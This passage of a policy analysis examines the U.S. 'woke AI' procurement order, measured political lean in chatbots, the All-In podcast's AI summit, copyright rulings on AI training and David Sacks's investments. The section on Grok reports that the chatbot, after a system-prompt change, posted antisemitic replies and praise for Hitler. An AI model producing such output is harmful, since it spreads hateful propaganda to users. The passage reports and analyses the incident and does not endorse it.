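Other evidence is less favorable to the companies. Harrison (2025) described research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors that found both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Washington Post analysis of newer models. On about 29 sensitive issues, GPT-5.5 leaned toward purely left-wing arguments nearly every time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only the right-leaning view.

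These findings support Sacks's premise that models lean left, but they don't fit well with his remark a year earlier that the problem was going away. They could still be consistent with Anthropic's scores, because a model can help conservatives and liberals equally well with persuasive essays and still give liberal answers when asked for its own opinion. An agency would have to decide whether neutrality meant equal help or balance in the model's own opinions.

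Even a perfect measure of political lean would not settle the matter, because the two principles, truth and neutrality, can conflict. A truthful answer about who won the 2020 presidential election contradicts Trump's repeated claims. Under the Energy Department's wording, a model that consistently gives this answer might count as disfavoring a viewpoint. The sensible reading is that truth comes first on factual questions and neutrality applies to questions of value, but people disagree about which questions are factual.

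The order's defenders can reply that officials don't need a precise scale to recognize a Black George Washington as an error, and that the order mostly calls for disclosure. This is a good answer to complaints about the order itself, but it is less convincing when clauses put payment at risk. According to 商傳媒, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told the GSA that perfect accuracy is impossible for systems that produce probabilistic answers, and asked for a standard of commercially reasonable effort instead. That seems fair for occasional errors, though it would make the clause harder to enforce against a vendor that made little effort.

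### One named ideology, and the pressure on speech

Although the order is about neutrality, it names only one ideology, DEI, which it calls one of the "most pervasive and destructive." It lists the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism among the problems, which might worry a developer whose model only explains those terms. Supporters can point out that "such as DEI" introduces an example and that the rule covers every dogma. Vought's memorandum and the GSA's revised clause, which came later, support their case by leaving DEI out. Still, vendors will probably read the order as well as the clause to judge what could get them into trouble.

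The free speech objection is that the government might use its purchases to change what companies tell everyone else. American law generally lets the government choose what it pays for. But in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups fighting AIDS adopt the government's position on prostitution to get federal money, because the condition reached beyond the program being funded. A similar worry applies to AI because a developer usually trains one model and sells it to everybody. The order lets agencies buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which suggests that the requirement covers how a model is trained as well as the version officials use.

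A vendor can often avoid the problem by giving the government version its own system prompt. Vought's memorandum mentions customizable instructions of this kind. If vendors do this, their public products can stay the same, and the order is much easier to defend as ordinary purchasing.

Sacks, however, wanted the order to affect more than federal purchasing. He described it as "a little bit of a shot across the bow" of Silicon Valley companies, telling them to play it straight, before he returned to what they sell to the government. The harm he feared was also mostly outside government, including to children who learn history from chatbots. The order would protect them only if companies changed the products they sell to the public. Friedberg's distinction between purchasing and private speech describes the order's text correctly, but Sacks's argument for the order depends on that wider effect.

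### Grok and Anthropic

The first obvious test was Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. In an update in early July 2025, about two weeks before the summit, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI removed the instruction that day and soon apologized. The company blamed an outdated instruction that had made Grok mirror posts on X, even extremist ones, and said the underlying model was not at fault, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

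Those outputs fail the truth-seeking principle, which applies regardless of the developer's intent. They also fail the first part of the neutrality principle, if Nazi propaganda counts as an ideological dogma. The second part is harder to apply because it forbids only judgments that a developer intentionally encodes and doesn't disclose to users. xAI intended Grok to be politically incorrect but says it didn't intend these outputs. By November, Grok's system prompt was public enough for Anthropic to use it in testing, so xAI could perhaps have passed the disclosure part of the test, which is the easiest to check on paper.

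Grok 4's score of 96% in that test does not contradict this, because Anthropic measured whether models treat ordinary political requests alike, and a new system prompt can change a chatbot's behavior overnight. Documents that an agency collects before buying offer little protection against such a change. The Energy Department's clause protects better because it requires advance notice of important changes to a model or its safety policies.

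xAI won a military contract within a week of the posts. In September the GSA made Grok available to every federal agency for 42 cents each until March 2027, according to Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025). At that price, withholding payment is hardly a threat, so the main penalty is the decommissioning bill. More than 30 groups had already asked Vought to block Grok as incompatible with Trump's order. Axios (2025) noted that most of them opposed many of Trump's other policies. J.B. Branch of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen told FedScoop that the government's interest in Grok "smacks of hypocrisy."

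When Senator Jacky Rosen described Grok's antisemitic outputs at a Senate hearing that September, Kratsios agreed that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate" and were the kind of behavior the order was meant to prevent. Public Citizen called his testimony an official acknowledgment that Grok's outputs violated the order. That goes a little too far, since he didn't say that the model then on sale failed the test, and the order gives vendors time to correct their mistakes. The September agreement also came before Vought's guidance, when agencies did not yet have to put the principles into contracts. But orders agencies have placed since December 2025 should include them, and Public Citizen (2026) found Grok still available across the government in February.

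It isn't clear that any agency has refused or dropped a vendor for failing the two principles. The government cut off Anthropic for a time in 2026, and Trump called it a "radical left, woke" company, but 商傳媒 traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer saw it as a national security threat. The GSA's first draft clause came out after that cutoff and would have let agencies use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The agency narrowed that license in June.

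## How far the podcast tested the policy

Friedberg's questions about procurement got Sacks to explain on air what the "woke AI" order would not do. The hosts make larger claims for their coverage. In All-In's *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap*, Calacanis said the summit "wasn't just a love letter to the administration." He said he was glad All-In had hosted it, because nobody had censored anything and the hosts "went right at hard topics." He also said that Trump's officials enjoy a debate, whereas Kamala Harris wouldn't come on the show.

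Long answers from officials are useful to the public even when the questions are friendly, and the podcast had the access to get them. Cabinet secretaries answered unscripted questions on stage, and earlier in 2025 the podcast had published a nearly two-hour interview with Lutnick.

Critics say the host's partners were promoting his own policy to people who would make money from it. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reported that almost everyone in the audience stood to profit from Trump's directives. Palihapitiya more or less agreed, saying in the recap that the speech, the orders and Trump's budget law gave "those of us that are in these markets" a lot of room to act. He said he had come away "really, really risk on," investors' slang for willing to make riskier investments.

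The newspaper also saw a proposal in which All-In asked sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events at the summit. All-In was originally going to host the summit alone. According to two people who spoke to the newspaper, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, didn't want the administration to appear to endorse the brand and asked for a co-host, so Sacks went to the Hill and Valley Forum. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that All-In lost money on the summit and that no VIP reception took place. Both claims may well be true, but they don't explain why All-In offered to sell access.

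### How the other hosts took the hard questions

Calacanis argued with two guests, Vance about immigration and Wright about solar power, and in the recap he listed both exchanges among his favorite moments. Friedberg objected as soon as energy came up, saying Calacanis had relied on claims that were "not facts and not true." He called the challenge "rough and inappropriate." Sacks, who had gone back to the White House for part of the day, said the first thing everyone told him when he returned was that Calacanis had been a jerk to Wright. He added that Calacanis had almost derailed the whole thing.

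Some of this was teasing, and the officials seem to have minded it less than the hosts did. Sacks said he had apologized to Wright's chief of staff, who told him Wright loved it. Wright also agreed to appear at the podcast's September conference.

Calacanis's claims were more accurate than his co-hosts acknowledged. He said that wind and solar supply up to 30% of Texas's power on some days, and that solar panels with batteries cost less than a new coal plant. Friedberg replied that Texas gets about 5% of its power from solar, that solar costs twice as much as natural gas, and that a gas plant can be running in under two years. But wind and solar supplied roughly a third of the electricity on Texas's main grid in 2024. Friedberg had also switched the comparison from coal to gas, and in 2025 buyers of large gas turbines often faced waits of several years. Friedberg's broader point, that the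 country needs a lot of reliable power soon, was reasonable.

### Who was not on stage

No speaker on the programme thought that AI development was moving dangerously fast. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, described two groups that had worked on AI policy under Biden and had now lost their influence: policy experts concerned with fairness and accountability, and safety researchers who warn of existential risk. Neither group had a speaker, and the populist wing of Trump's own movement had none either. Its best-known voice on AI, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, wants AI companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence until people understand the risks better.

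The organizers had only ten days to find speakers, and administrations don't normally invite opponents to a policy launch. But Friedberg said they turned away many technology executives who wanted to speak, to make sure "we got our message across."

It would have been easier to discuss the risks in the recap, where Sacks repeated the plan's promise to monitor for unforeseen risks. Calacanis answered "Fantastic" and moved on. None of the hosts asked who would do the monitoring or what would happen if those people found something.

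### The jobs claim

Friedberg mainly wanted to dispel the "myth that AI is just here to destroy jobs." Inviting companies from growing industries could only produce good news, because a company that is hiring can send its chief executive to Washington, but the people it no longer needs to hire can't be invited when even they don't know they would have been hired.

In the All-In Podcast session with Vance, Calacanis guessed that each humanoid robot in a factory would replace five or six jobs, and said nobody in technology knew how quickly this would happen. He then asked who would be responsible for the displaced workers: the administration, the technologists, the market or nobody.

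Vance replied that if robots were taking all the jobs, labor productivity would be soaring, whereas it was flat. He concluded that America had too little technology that raises productivity. He also said that there are more bank tellers now than before cash machines arrived in the 1970s, and that they are better paid. He worried instead about companies that lay off 9,000 Americans and then apply for visas to bring in foreign workers. He named Microsoft, but admitted he hadn't yet spoken to the company. He never said who would be responsible, and another host turned the conversation to college degrees.

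Vance's productivity test can only detect displacement that has already happened, and Calacanis had asked about the future. "Flat" was also loose, since output per hour rose by more than 2% in 2024, according to official figures. Bank tellers are a better example, but they can also be used to argue against him. Their numbers grew for decades after the cash machine was introduced because branches became cheaper to run, then fell sharply after about 2010 as customers stopped visiting them.

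In the recap on All-In, Calacanis mentioned a Financial Times chart in which men in their twenties with college degrees were no longer less likely to be unemployed than men without them. The cause could be AI taking over entry-level office work, but the chart can't separate AI from other reasons for weak hiring. Friedberg's building boom would do little to help these graduates, because many of the jobs will end when the data centers are finished, and few of them suit someone who trained for office work.

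### The copyright dispute

The hosts disagreed most about copyright, which the AI Action Plan doesn't address. Trump had raised it in his speech. In All-In's recording, he says that an AI program can't succeed if its developers must pay for every article and book, that China isn't paying, and that a person who learns from a book doesn't violate copyright. He adds that AI still can't copy or plagiarize. In effect, he was asking for a broad reading of fair use, the American rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

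Sacks and Friedberg defended him. Friedberg argued that a model learns patterns from what it reads, as a novelist does, and breaks the law only if its output contains protected material. Sacks framed the question as whether models may "do math on the Internet." He warned that the United States would lose the AI race if its companies had to negotiate with every website while Chinese companies trained on everything, pirated or not.

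Calacanis, who has made his living from media as well as investing, said that artists should decide how others use their work. He called the fear of China "bullshit," arguing that Chinese theft doesn't entitle American companies to steal from Americans. He pointed out that the technology industry had spent decades asking Washington to stop China from taking its secrets.

The hosts disagreed less than it sounded. Friedberg accepted that developers should pay for paywalled articles and remove pirated books, and Sacks was willing to let websites opt out, so the dispute was mainly about pages anyone can read for free. Calacanis's reply on China is a good one if training without permission is theft, but the hosts disagreed about whether it is. Sacks assumed that the only alternative to free use was millions of separate contracts. But radio stations play music under blanket licenses without negotiating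 with each songwriter, and something similar might work for text.

Two federal judges in San Francisco had ruled in June 2025, about five weeks before the recap, on whether training AI on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that it was. He compared the plaintiffs' fear of competing works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write, an argument close to Friedberg's. But he held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's library of pirated books. The company agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

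Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but largely because the authors had presented weak evidence. He thought training without permission would often be illegal. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a model lets one person produce countless competing works. He also dismissed the idea that having to pay would stop the technology, reasoning that companies that expected to earn billions from it would find a way to compensate authors.

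These are trial court decisions that don't bind other judges, but they favor Sacks and Friedberg on training with lawfully acquired work. They don't support Sacks's argument about China, which is really a reason for Congress to change the law. Anthropic's settlement is also slight evidence against that argument, since the company built Mythos within a year of it, though a duty to license everything would cost far more than one settlement.

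The hosts also made opposite predictions about licensing when they discussed a report that Amazon would pay the New York Times at least $20 million a year for its content. Palihapitiya thought prices had peaked and would only fall. He assumed copyrights would become worthless, and doubted that patents or copyrights would still exist in five years. When the company of the YouTube star MrBeast licensed its videos to OpenAI, he said, he had argued on the company's board for a short contract. Calacanis said the Amazon deal was only the beginning and expected the Times to sign ten like it. He thought the newspaper had made this one partly to show a court that OpenAI's unlicensed use had cost it money.

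Calacanis has been closer to right than Palihapitiya so far. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, had already exceeded Amazon's price. Meta signed up several news publishers in December 2025, and reportedly agreed the following March to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year. Calacanis's legal theory has done less well, since both Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training-license fees as harm. Most prices remain secret, and a few large publishers may be doing well while everyone else gets nothing, so Palihapitiya could still prove right about the typical writer.

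### Sacks's investments

Sacks kept his job at Craft Ventures while he worked at the White House. He could do this as a "special government employee", an unpaid temporary adviser who may work up to 130 days a year. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver. The White House gave Sacks two, one for crypto and one for AI. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the first, which covers "particular matters of general applicability", meaning rules for a whole industry rather than decisions about a single company. The White House justified the waivers by saying that he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

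The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held directly or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings classed 438 of those 449 as software or hardware companies, even though 41 had AI in their names. The figure of 449 probably overstates his conflicts of interest, since by 2025 almost every software startup advertised some use of AI. But his public filings don't give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates of his sales, so outsiders can't judge whether the remaining stakes were insubstantial.

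Hoffman called the story of a conflict false and said Sacks's government role had cost him money. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that Sacks declined an interview and responded on All-In instead. He said he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars, at a substantial cost to his wealth, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. Kathleen Clark, an ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" that worked like a pardon in advance.

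The Times did not show that Sacks changed any policy to enrich himself, and selling his stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI may well have cost him a lot of money. But he kept stakes in hundreds of other companies. His friendships matter too. The newspaper reported that in July 2025 he and Huang urged Trump to allow sales of Nvidia's chips in China, and that Trump approved them before the meeting ended. Later that month, Sacks's co-hosts interviewed Huang at the summit. Hoffman said that Sacks had formed his views by talking to many people, not just Huang. Bannon told Michigan Public that Sacks's judgment troubled him more than Sacks's conflicts of interest, and that he saw no effort to reduce the risks of AI.

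### The hosts' influence since the summit

Sacks left the czar's job in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which writes reports and recommendations for the president. Its members include Friedberg, the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Sacks, reports in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that 12 of the 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. Like the summit's programme, the council therefore includes few people from outside the industry.

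The seats probably matter less than Sacks's access to Trump. As czar, he helped shape the December 2025 order against state AI laws, an idea the White House had shelved the first few times he proposed it. After he left, he still helped weaken the plan for reviewing frontier models. Basu reported that he has also endorsed a midterm election campaign of more than $100 million against candidates who want tougher AI rules. A White House spokesman defended Trump's contact with technology leaders, saying the president listens to a variety of experts.

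The podcast's influence has limits. Calacanis often criticizes Trump over Iran and inflation. When Trump created a new AI czar position in September 2026, Palihapitiya was among the rumored candidates, but in October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. Clayton will lead a White House "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.
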